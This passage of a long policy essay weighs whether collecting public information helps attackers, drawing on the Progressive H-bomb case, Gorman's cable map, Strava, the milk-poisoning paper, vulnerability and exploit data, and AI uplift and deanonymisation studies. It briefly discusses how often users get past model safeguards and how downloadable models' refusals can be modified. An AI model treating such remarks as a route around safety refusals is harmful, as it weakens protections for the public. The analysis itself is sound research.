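Even so, Energy Department reviewers withheld every bibliographic entry for the open publications the team had consulted. Each publication was available in a library, but the list would have shown which ones three successful designers had found worth reading. This is the closest parallel to a repository in nuclear history, and officials treated the expert selection of public documents as sensitive in itself. Their decision doesn't prove that the list was dangerous. The Archive accepts that design information deserves special protection but thinks the reviewers probably cut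 too much from a related report.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government tried to apply the same reasoning to a magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had read published material, toured weapons plants and questioned scientists to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, planned to print his findings to show that nuclear secrecy was an illusion. In February its managing editor sent a draft to the Department of Energy and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that a significant part was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

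The editors argued that any diligent person could find everything in the article. The government answered that some of it had never been public. According to Judge Robert Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the government also claimed that it could censor public information which became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". Its main argument was that the article was dangerous because it explained concepts that nobody had previously disclosed "in conjunction with one another".

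Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, swore that the article's main concepts did not appear in the public literature. Theodore Postol, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, supported the magazine with an affidavit based on published sources, including an article by Bethe.

On 26 March, Warren ordered the magazine not to publish the disputed passages. He believed it was the first order of its kind in American history. He found that the article contained vital concepts he couldn't find in public sources, and he thought that recognising and assembling the public parts had taken skill. Published sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type the United States used. An article that identified it could therefore give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys".

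Warren relied on both unpublished concepts and the value of putting the facts together, so his decision doesn't show whether he would have stopped an article made entirely of public facts. He also took the small number of countries with hydrogen bombs, five after 26 years, as evidence that the information was hard to find. This is weak evidence, because he had already accepted that building one takes a large, sophisticated industry, which alone could explain the small number.

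Warren's main argument was about unequal risks. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but if he wrongly let it publish, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". This compares the worst outcomes but not their probabilities. By the same argument, a judge could suppress almost any article on a sufficiently terrible weapon. The argument is strong only if the article would noticeably raise the chance of disaster, and the experts disagreed about whether it would. Warren had considered appointing his own panel of experts to advise on this, but decided that they would only add more opinions.

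In May a researcher working for the American Civil Liberties Union found weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Officials withdrew them, saying someone had declassified them by mistake, and Warren left his order in place. Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, wrote a long letter to Senator Charles Percy with his own account of the bomb and sent copies to newspapers. A paper in Madison, where the magazine was based, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case the next day. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. No higher court ruled on whether the government may censor a private author for combining public facts.

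### Did the lawsuit reveal more than the article?

Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the possibility that the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress it, and to some extent it did. A foreign scientist reading Morland's article in a small magazine would have had good reason to doubt it, because Morland was an amateur making an educated guess. After the lawsuit, the same scientist could read in a published court ruling that the article was more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in the public literature.

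Some invented numbers show how much a lawsuit can reveal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an article like this is right. Suppose also that officials sue over 90 percent of correct articles but only 5 percent of wrong ones. Once they sue, the chance that the article is right becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82.

The reader has learned a great deal without reading the article. Officials could avoid this by never commenting on articles, as the appeals court in Bassiouni suggested for records requests, but then they couldn't ask an editor to remove anything.

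The lawsuit also led more people to collect public facts about the bomb. It gave the ACLU's researcher a reason to search the library shelves and Hansen a reason to write his letter. It seems very likely that trying to suppress the article attracted more attention than quiet publication would have, although a cover story about the secret of the hydrogen bomb would have been noticed anyway. Whether the attempt also did more harm is unclear. There is no public evidence that any country built a hydrogen bomb sooner because of the article, the letter or the lawsuit, but a country that had done so would be unlikely to announce it.

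### What documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, give a reason to worry less about collections of documents. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which exists only in people who have learned by doing. Their everyday example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle. If building nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, someone who had read every weapons document would still be far from able to build a weapon.

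Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they point out that the Soviets had Fuchs's description of the bomb, excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several of its scientists had worked on the original. Dennis adds the case of Pakistan, which according to news reports received a bomb blueprint from China in 1982. The blueprint seems to have saved Pakistan very little time.

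When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its designers could read everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two test devices failed. One explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing.

These cases all have other possible explanations. The Soviets had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Livermore's designers deliberately tried something unlike the Los Alamos weapons, so they might have done much better by copying. Mackenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge delays a weapons programme and makes it more expensive, but probably doesn't stop it.

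Tacit knowledge doesn't always stay tacit. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a standard method of copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into machines that a laboratory can now buy and train its staff to use. A collection of documents about PCR would have been much more useful to a novice after the machines went on sale than before. The nuclear evidence therefore doesn't automatically apply to other fields. The keeper of a repository has to ask how much skill a reader would still need today, and the answer may change.

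### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. This material is scarce, and producing it takes large plants that are hard to hide. Officials who let out too many facts could therefore still hope that controlling the material would prevent a weapon from being built.

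Hacking has no equivalent to plutonium. A hacker needs software, which anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost. Someone who learned from the Smyth Report that a bomb was possible still had to build an industry to make one, but someone who learns from a capability report that a particular model can break into networks may only have to download the model, or pay for access and get past its safeguards. Much of the skill is also already built into the model, as it is in a PCR machine. A list that identifies the most capable model with the weakest safeguards could therefore be more useful to an adversary than a list of physics papers was to a country without plutonium.

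Biology lies in between. Someone working with pathogens still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and uplift studies try to measure how much an AI system makes up for a lack of skill.

Capability reports are less dangerous than nuclear facts in one respect, because they can go out of date. The physics of a bomb doesn't change, so a reading list that was useful in 1967 may still be useful, and reviewers were still censoring the Nth Country reports almost sixty years later. A change to a model's safeguards can make an old capability report useless to an attacker, but only if the model runs solely on the developer's computers. If anyone can download the model, old copies stay in circulation, and knowing what they can do remains useful.

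## Have collections of public information helped attackers?

The Nth Country Experiment showed that able people could design a weapon from open publications, but they worked for a government laboratory. The evidence about other collections of public information should be graded by what was actually observed. In some cases, people only warned that an attacker could use the collection. In others, someone with no harmful intent worked out something sensitive from it. The strongest evidence is actual use by an attacker, which is rare.

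### Gorman's map of the cables

Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University in Virginia, used only public material from the internet to map American businesses and the fibre-optic cables that connect them (Blumenfeld, 2003, *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat*, Washington Post). His professor called the dissertation "tedious and unimportant", but Richard Clarke, until recently the White House's cyberterrorism chief, said that Gorman and the professor should burn it once Gorman had his grade. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called it "a cookbook". When Gorman and his research partner showed it to technology chiefs from large financial companies, the executives suggested not letting them leave the building with the laptop.

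The university decided that Gorman would publish only the most general parts of his work, and the Post agreed not to print his results. There is no public record of an attack that used the map, but so few people saw the details that this is weak evidence of how dangerous it was.

The executives' reaction is slightly better evidence that the collection revealed something new. Gorman could click on a single cable into a Manhattan office and see the names of 25 telecommunications companies. A bank that bought services from two of them, in case one failed, might have lost both if somebody cut that cable. According to Blumenfeld, the executives were amazed at how much their systems depended on one another and planned an exercise simulating a bomb and a cyber attack, so the map had already helped defenders.

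### Strava's map of everyone's exercise

Strava, a fitness-tracking company, combined 13 trillion location points from its users into a map of where people run and cycle. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, a student in Sydney, noticed that the map showed American military bases. In a war zone, soldiers and aid workers may be almost the only people wearing trackers, as Fortune (2018) explained, so their activity is easier to spot than it would be in Europe or North America, where many people record their exercise.

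Ruser's discovery showed that people could infer the locations of military bases from Strava's map. *Strava suggests military users 'opt out' of heatmap as row deepens* (Hern, 2018) reports Strava's reply that its users had already made the information public. That was true, but before the map appeared, a snooper would have needed to know whose runs to look up. Wired reported that other public sources had already revealed many of the bases, so the map gave away less new information than it seemed to. Experts worried more about the risk to individuals. One researcher claimed to have used public Strava data to follow a French soldier home from an overseas deployment.

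In August 2018 the US Defense Department banned location features on devices in deployed areas, according to the Pentagon's *New Policy Prohibits GPS Tracking in Deployed Settings*. The ban resembles the keystone principle because it protected the individual pieces of location data instead of the map.

An attacker may have used Strava in July 2023, when a gunman killed Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander, on a morning run in Krasnodar. The Record's *Russian naval officer killed near home may have been tracked on Strava* reported that his profile was public. According to the Saudi Gazette, the BBC found that the profile showed frequent runs through the area where he died, but somebody had also posted his address on a Ukrainian website. Ukraine's military intelligence chief denied involvement. Nobody has shown that the killer used Strava, and if he did, he would have needed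 only Rzhitsky's profile, not the combined map.

### A paper about milk

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled the harm terrorists could do by poisoning part of the American milk supply. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish their paper on 25 May. *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that the US health department objected, and that the journal waited about a month before publishing the paper without substantive changes.

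Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, supported publication because he could find nothing in the paper that was both important to a terrorist and not already available online. He also argued that publishing such analysis can make a country safer, and Wein added that publication lets the public press officials who are slow to act. The department still opposed publication but couldn't block unclassified work. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill* reports that Wein had briefed senior officials the previous autumn and heard nothing back.

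Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association agreed that the idea was old. In the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, Detlefsen writes that the industry had worked on the same scenario with regulators since 2002, and that government scientists had studied it in the 1950s. But Detlefsen thought this was a poor reason to publish. Even if trained terrorists already know an idea, an unstable person may get it from the news, and more than 500 newspapers had covered the paper. Lewis and colleagues make a similar point about biological information. Detlefsen's evidence of copycat crime is weak, though. Part of it is a count of web pages containing both "copycat" and "Columbine", the name of a school where two students carried out a massacre.

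The milk paper is another warning, and no known attack has followed its scenario. Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist, disputed the paper's assumptions, including how easily terrorists could get the poison. If Leitenberg was right, the attack may never have been practical, so the lack of one doesn't show that Alberts judged the risk of publication correctly.

### What would an attacker miss?

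After September 2001, US agencies removed some maps and location data from their websites. The government's mapping agency asked the research organisation RAND whether an attacker could have used such information. For *Mapping the Risks* (2004), RAND searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices at 30 agencies that published location data. From these, it picked 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about important sites.

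RAND's mapping experts first looked at the datasets, and its specialists in attack planning then rated how useful each would be to an attacker. A "high" rating meant an attack would be impossible without the dataset, and "medium" meant the dataset could help but wasn't necessary. The team also looked for substitutes, including more than 300 sources outside the federal government and whatever a visitor could see in person. It ranked each dataset's significance by how useful it was and how hard its information was to replace.

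| RAND's judgment | Datasets | Share of 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to replace | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The number of useful datasets at first seemed about 14 times higher than it was. An offshore oil platform in California shows why substitutes matter so much. A federal website gave the platform's location, but so did nautical charts, which have to show it so that ships can avoid it. The county also published a map of it, and a scuba-diving magazine had a picture.

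The marginal risk of a source is what an attacker would lose if it disappeared. By RAND's ranking, the attacker would lose little in all but four cases. Agencies had withdrawn or restricted 39 of the datasets since the attacks, including the four most significant. The other 35 all ranked below medium in significance, so restricting them probably added very little security.

RAND also doubted that secrecy would stop a determined attacker, who can choose another target or settle for a good-enough result. In one simulated attack, making the location data much less precise hardly reduced the chance of success. This weakens the case against ranked lists, because a ranking mainly helps an attacker who wants the best target and can't find it otherwise.

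The study has serious limits. The ratings were the opinions of RAND's own experts, and the team couldn't open two of the four most significant datasets because agencies had password-protected them. RAND also excluded new information that someone might create by combining sources, and said its results did not rule out that danger. In the notation used earlier, RAND estimated h(i) for hundreds of items but not H(S).

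But some of the datasets were already small collections. About 40 percent of the 70 with at least low significance were tools that let a user analyse or compare sites, often by combining different data. RAND thought such tools might help an attacker choose a target, but that simple analysis of other sources could reproduce most of them. It made an exception for data that reveals a hidden choke point in a power grid or telecommunications network, as Gorman's map did.

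### How often do attackers use the public list of software flaws?

Software gives much better evidence, because both publication and attacks leave dated records. When somebody discloses a flaw, it usually gets an identifier in a public list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, used a copy that held 418,263 records in November 2026. Anyone can search the list, and many entries have severity scores, so it is about as close to a repository of dangers as anything that exists.

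Attackers use very few of the security flaws that are made public. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024) cites a figure of 2 percent for the share of published flaws with observed attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) gives newer figures for thirteen large American firms and organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. They had 9,246 published flaws between January 2024 and March 2026, and by late October 2026 there was evidence that attackers had used 221 of them, or 2.4 percent. In 57 percent of those cases, the attackers had used the flaw before it was published. That leaves about 95 flaws, roughly 1 percent of the total, for which evidence of attack came only after publication.

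Publication can still matter a great deal for that small group. In 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. As Bonhomme and Dulaunoy recount, the attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average, and the volume of attacks afterward rose by up to 100,000-fold, though that was the largest increase, not a typical one. But attackers had already found these flaws worth using, and the study compared attacks before and after disclosure without a similar group of undisclosed flaws.

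### Does working code bring more attacks?

A software flaw becomes easier to use when somebody publishes an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Exploit-DB is a public collection of exploits. For years, studies have linked public exploits to attacks. *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* (2017), for example, cites earlier research that found the existence of demonstration code, or of an exploit for sale on a black market, to be a strong sign of risk.

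The current figures also show a strong correlation between public exploits and attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found public exploits for 36.4 percent of 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks. An earlier study by Allen Householder and colleagues found them for 4.2 percent of listed flaws (3,164 of 75,807). Attacked flaws are almost nine times as likely to have public exploits, though the two studies cover different periods and sources.

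This could mean that attackers copy the code. But researchers and criminals may also choose the same flaws because both prefer widely used software, and some researchers write exploit code only after an attack makes a flaw famous. Attackers also don't always need a public exploit, since nearly two thirds of the attacked flaws had no recorded one.

Bad records can also create a false link between publication and attacks. In their first draft, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had 5,620 dates for the start of attacks. They discovered that 40 percent of these were dates on which Exploit-DB had published code, because a program had filed the entries under the wrong heading. Anyone who used the uncorrected data would have found that attacks often began on the day an exploit was added to Exploit-DB. After the correction, the number of flaws that attackers had supposedly used before disclosure fell from 458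 to 86.

Criminals also make collections, and for these there is evidence of use in real attacks. Exploit kits bundle several exploits for sale. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared their contents with the security firm Symantec's records and found that attackers did use the flaws in the kits. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) examined a criminal market and found that attackers had used 93 percent of the critical flaws traded there and 62 percent of the others. These rates are far above 2 percent, but sellers stock what buyers want, so the sale may not have caused the attacks. The kits also contain finished tools, which capability reports do not, so these collections are a poor guide to the danger of gathering such reports.

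### An experiment nobody designed

To separate cause from correlation, a researcher needs something that increases the publication of flaws without first changing what attackers want. Anthropic's Project Glasswing did this in April 2026 by giving selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own and open-source software. Mosk used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in these organisations' published flaws with the change at firms without access.

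Disclosures by the Glasswing firms more than doubled relative to Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. Chinese products are a poor comparison for attacks because evidence of attacks on them tends to appear much later, so Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms from outside China. Relative to those firms, disclosures rose by two thirds or more, and the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. The number of flaws that attackers used within three months did not change significantly, and was about 6.5 a month both before and after the launch.

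A public forecasting system gave the added flaws about the same chance of being attacked as earlier ones. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws, so a longer list doesn't produce proportionately more attacks. This implies that adding 100 entries to a repository may matter less than adding one that is more useful to attackers than anything they already have.

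The evidence isn't conclusive. The comparison with the 26 firms includes only flaws published in the first two months after the launch, because Anthropic then widened access. Mosk says the data rule out a doubling but not a moderate change in either direction. Mosk's count also covers the number of flaws attackers used, not the number of victims each attack reached, so the 100,000-fold increase in the older study could happen again without changing it.

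There is less evidence that public lists make people install fixes sooner. Software makers in Mosk's study fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, even though they had many more to fix, but the data don't show when customers installed the fixes. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found a dated fix for only 15.7 percent of attacked flaws. Where the first recorded fix came after disclosure, the median delay was 13.3 days. Without similar unlisted flaws for comparison, these figures can't show whether publication made anyone act sooner.

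None of these studies isolates the effect of collecting. Mosk counts an exploit as public whether it was posted on an ordinary code-sharing site or added to a popular testing tool, although only the tool is a collection. A better test would compare attacks before and after a collection added exploit code that was already public. Another would compare attacks before and after a collection closed. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found 11,222 references to exploit reports on SecurityFocus, a security website that is no longer maintained, and concluded that more than 10,000 of the reports had probably become inaccessible. If attacks on those flaws fell afterwards while attacks on similar flaws continued, that would suggest the collection had helped attackers.

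### How much does the absence of known attacks prove?

How far silence should reassure anyone depends on whether misuse would have come to light. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a collection has helped an attacker, and a 10 percent chance that the public would find out if it had. If nobody reports any misuse, the chance that it has helped falls only to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 0.28.

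If the public would find out 90 percent of the time, the same lack of reports would reduce the probability to about 4 percent. Gorman's map and the milk paper are probably closer to the first case, because an attacker has no reason to list sources and an investigator who finds a severed cable can't tell which map the culprit used.

Software is closer to the second case, because security firms run decoy computers and keep catalogues of attacks. Even so, a lack of evidence can be misleading for months. Attackers eventually used about 1.6 percent of the Chinese firms' flaws in Mosk's data, similar to the rate for most other firms. But the first evidence took a median of 175 days to appear, compared with zero days for the Glasswing firms. Someone who checked after 90 days would have seen evidence of attacks on only 0.6 percent of the Chinese firms' flaws, and might have concluded that attackers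 weren't very interested in Chinese products.

Three famous cases are also too few to establish a rate. Even if every misuse came to light, finding no misuse in three collections would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with attackers misusing as many as 63 percent of such collections.

The cases aren't a random sample either. People study a collection after it has alarmed somebody, so the famous ones are probably more dangerous than average. But alarm also leads to restrictions, as it did for Gorman, and these make later misuse less likely. Hardly anyone investigates ordinary collections such as street maps and business directories, so attackers could use them without anybody noticing.

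## Does AI make a human-built collection redundant?

Sean Gorman had to find and combine the public records behind his cable map himself. An AI agent, meaning a model that can search the web and use tools without step-by-step instructions, can now do much of that work. If an adversary's agent can find, read and join the public capability reports in an hour, a repository that took its keeper months to build saves the adversary only an hour. By the same argument, the repository is less useful to defenders, who can run agents too.

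How far this holds depends on how thorough the agent is. In the earlier search for ten scattered tips, someone who found each with probability 0.8 had a chance of about 0.11 of finding them all, so a complete collection added 0.89. If AI raises the chance of finding each tip to 0.98, the chance of a full set becomes

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82,

and the collection adds only 0.18.

| Chance of finding each tip | Chance of finding all ten | What a complete collection adds |
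|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The repository becomes nearly redundant only if agents miss almost nothing. A single obscure tip can keep an agent from completing the set. If an agent finds each of nine tips with probability 0.98 but the tenth with probability 0.5, it finds all ten 42 percent of the time. Running a second agent may not help much, because two agents that use the same search engine tend to miss the same pages.

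### Agents that name people from scattered traces

Privacy researchers have measured how well AI combines public information. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent to identify the person by searching the web. It identified 226 of them correctly (67 percent), got 25 wrong and declined to guess for 86.

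Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. If a human investigator needed three hours per person, the same job would take about half a working year. The agent made the search cheaper, but Lermen and colleagues don't think it noticed anything that a skilled investigator would have missed. They conclude that "practical obscurity" no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. The Supreme Court relied on the same idea in the rap-sheet case, and its reasoning gets weaker as searching gets cheaper.

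The 67 percent probably overstates the danger to people who try to stay anonymous, since everyone in the test had chosen to reveal who they were. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25 and 52 percent. The researchers also tried it on interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. It named 11 of the scientists, and nine of those names seemed right, but the researchers had to check by hand because they had no list of the true identities.

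In a separate test, the researchers matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles using a fixed sequence of steps, tuned so that 99 percent of the answers it gave were correct. Search alone found 4.4 percent of the matches. When a model also reasoned about the most promising candidates, the figure rose to 45.1 percent. AI can therefore make some of the judgments needed to join records, as well as find the records.

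Capability reports should be easier to find than somebody's second account, because their publishers want people to read them, but they may be harder to join correctly. An agent can check a person's identity against several clues, but it can't tell whether two laboratories ran the same version of a test if neither report gives the version. Errors also accumulate over several joins, even at the 90 percent accuracy the agent reached on Hacker News users.

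### AI against an internet search

Uplift studies in biology also test the argument, by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. The concern behind them goes back to at least 2023, when OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 pointed to the model's ability to compile public but hard-to-find information in a form non-experts could understand. The first experiments found little effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that an OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain over the internet. A RAND exercise found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI.

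Later models did much better on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from 2025, and the others had only the internet. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, so even the AI users got most answers wrong. On most sets, the models alone scored higher than the novices using them.

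The exception to the overall pattern is the result most relevant to repositories. In one virology task, every participant received the key published paper. The AI group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582, which are statistically similar scores. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If they are right, AI and a good collection are substitutes, so someone who has one gains less from the other. But this is one task, and it had flaws. The participants' instructions omitted a required section, some models refused to help, and the models didn't receive the paper.

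Even on the other tasks, finding documents may not have been the main benefit of AI. Participants most often chose explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help (35 percent), ahead of finding information (25 percent). The AI group's answers also showed more correction of major errors, which Zhang and colleagues think may explain the gains better than information gathering does. A repository can't correct its reader's mistakes, so AI may have tutored participants as well as replacing the repository.

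Laboratory work has produced different results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to AI or the internet alone for eight weeks of tasks that together model the production of a virus. The developers' safety classifiers were off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

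The AI group did get further through most of the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with an uncertainty range from 0.74, which would mean AI made people less successful, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

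Practical skill may have been less of an obstacle than the trial's results first suggested. This matters because neither AI nor a repository would have helped much if practical skill was the obstacle. For one task, the original analysis recorded that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right DNA fragments, but only 12 of them (21 percent) succeeded. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, found that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 percent.

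Some of the failures came from bad AI advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. An expert's vetted answer might therefore have helped these novices more than the AI did in 2025, and would add less now. The reanalysis can't show that the people who used the wrong fragments would have succeeded with the right ones, but it is evidence against relying on inexperience for protection. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that biosecurity professionals risk relying on it too much.

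None of these experiments compared a group given a repository with a group asked to build its own using AI. A keeper needs that comparison, and it would take far fewer resources than an eight-week laboratory study. Even a good trial would leave some doubt about AI's practical effects. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate them.

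### What an agent can't or won't supply

A repository may contain documents that aren't on the public web, such as incident accounts that companies shared with the keeper in confidence. No agent can find these, so the argument that agents could easily assemble the same collection doesn't apply to them. That argument applies only partly to expert judgment. An agent can rate the reliability of 40 hacking scores, but an adversary who can't tell good ratings from bad gains less from its ratings than from those of someone who ran the tests or questioned the people who did.

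AI developers also train their models to refuse some requests, whereas a static web page shows the same content to everyone. An adversary who can't get a model to produce a dangerous synthesis could read one that a keeper had posted. This objection is stronger if refusals are reliable, but the evidence on that is mixed. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) notes that Meta claimed a 98 percent refusal rate on bioweapons for its Muse Spark model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, however, 89.6 percent of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. Those models date from 2025, and some newer ones, such as the production versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, are stricter.

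Refusals are less reliable when anyone can download a model, because people can then modify it. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, which the company released for download, refuses harmful requests or steers away from them 88.9 percent of the time on average. That figure describes only the version that Reflection released. Beam also complies with only 81.5 percent of harmless requests, so a defender may need a repository for the same reason that an adversary might want one, which is that the model won't always help.

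AI models probably wouldn't refuse most requests to compile capability reports. A security team and a criminal could both ask for a table of published hacking scores, and a model couldn't tell them apart from the request alone. Refusals matter more for narrower requests, such as a ranking of models by how much harm they could do and how weak their safeguards are. A model might reasonably decline to write that ranking, and a collection's keeper who published it would remove whatever protection the refusal gave.

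An AI agent that comes across a complete, well-labelled collection no longer has to find each report, and the collection would also correct some of the mistakes the agent makes when combining reports. AI therefore makes a public repository less necessary for an adversary but easier to use, because the agent can find it without the adversary knowing it exists.

Developers may also train new models on the repository's contents. Reflection AI trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, including material from curated web pages and PDFs, and companies usually publish system cards as PDFs. Once a model has been trained on the repository, the keeper can't remove an entry from the model. The danger is greater for ratings and rankings that exist only in the repository than for plain scores, because the original reports of those scores are on the web and may enter the same training data.

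### The Pentagon and its weapons reports

Defence officials have worried for several years about AI that combines unclassified data. At a Pentagon conference in 2024, someone asked Navy Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the department's task force on generative AI, whether such systems might reveal secrets by combining this data. "I can't officially say if it's a problem yet," Lugo replied, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO developing ‘classification guide’ for large language models*. But he was fairly confident that it could happen, because people could combine unclassified data before generative AI. He was concerned about the speed of the new systems and the amount of information they could reach.

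Lugo gave the example of someone who combines several minor details about military operations to learn where a unit will be and when. He added that maintenance manuals might also reveal too much in combination. But he doubted whether anyone could trust that a model's conclusions were real, a problem an adversary would share. His team was writing a guide to classification for language models.

ISOO's government-wide notice of March 2026 forbids staff to enter classified or controlled information into AI systems that are connected to the internet or otherwise not approved for such information. It has no rule for outsiders who use AI to combine what agencies have already published.

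On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon office that tests weapons removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, all unclassified, which describe how well major weapons work and what is wrong with them. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the department's explanation that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. Amy Henninger, the office's director, ordered the removal, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Readers now officially need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check.

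The office had removed the collection but left many of its items online. POGO, a non-profit group that monitors the US government, found that in mid-August anyone who knew the address or used a search engine could still reach the reports on the same website. It then published its own archive of them. The annual reports were easy to gather because there is only one a year. POGO was less sure that it had every list of the programmes the office oversees, because those appear irregularly. The official page had been useful partly because readers could trust that it was complete.

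Critics doubt that AI was the real reason. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), Warren and Representative Donald Norcross call the justification unclear because the reports were unclassified. POGO points to laws that require the office to write an unclassified annual report and the Pentagon to post it online. The department had cut the office's civilian posts from 126 to 30 the year before. In Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense calls it "suspicious" that the cuts came before a proposal for a huge increase in military spending. Officials under the previous administration tried to restrict the reports with a different label but gave up after public criticism.

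The stated worry could still be sincere. Someone who compares 25 years of reports may well notice a recurring weakness that no single report reveals. But removing links is a poor defence against AI, because it hinders an agent with a search engine less than it hinders almost any human reader. A foreign intelligence service that cared about the reports could also have copied them at any time since 2000.

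### Which items should have stayed private?

The Pentagon's difficulty is general. Suppose an adversary needs all ten tips and has an agent with a 0.82 chance of finding all of them. Closing the repository lowers the adversary's chance of getting the full set from 1 to 0.82. If one of the ten were unpublished and had no substitute, the chance would be zero.

In the notation used earlier, AI raises U(S), the harm when all the reports are public but nobody has gathered them. This shrinks the keeper's contribution, H(S) − U(S), but not the total harm, H(S). More of the responsibility therefore falls on the companies and institutes that publish the reports, which have to ask what each new one would add for a reader who already has all the others. Quist wanted classification officers to assume such a reader when they applied the keystone principle. In 1991 that reader would have been an unusually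 diligent spy, but now an ordinary person with a good agent fits the description.

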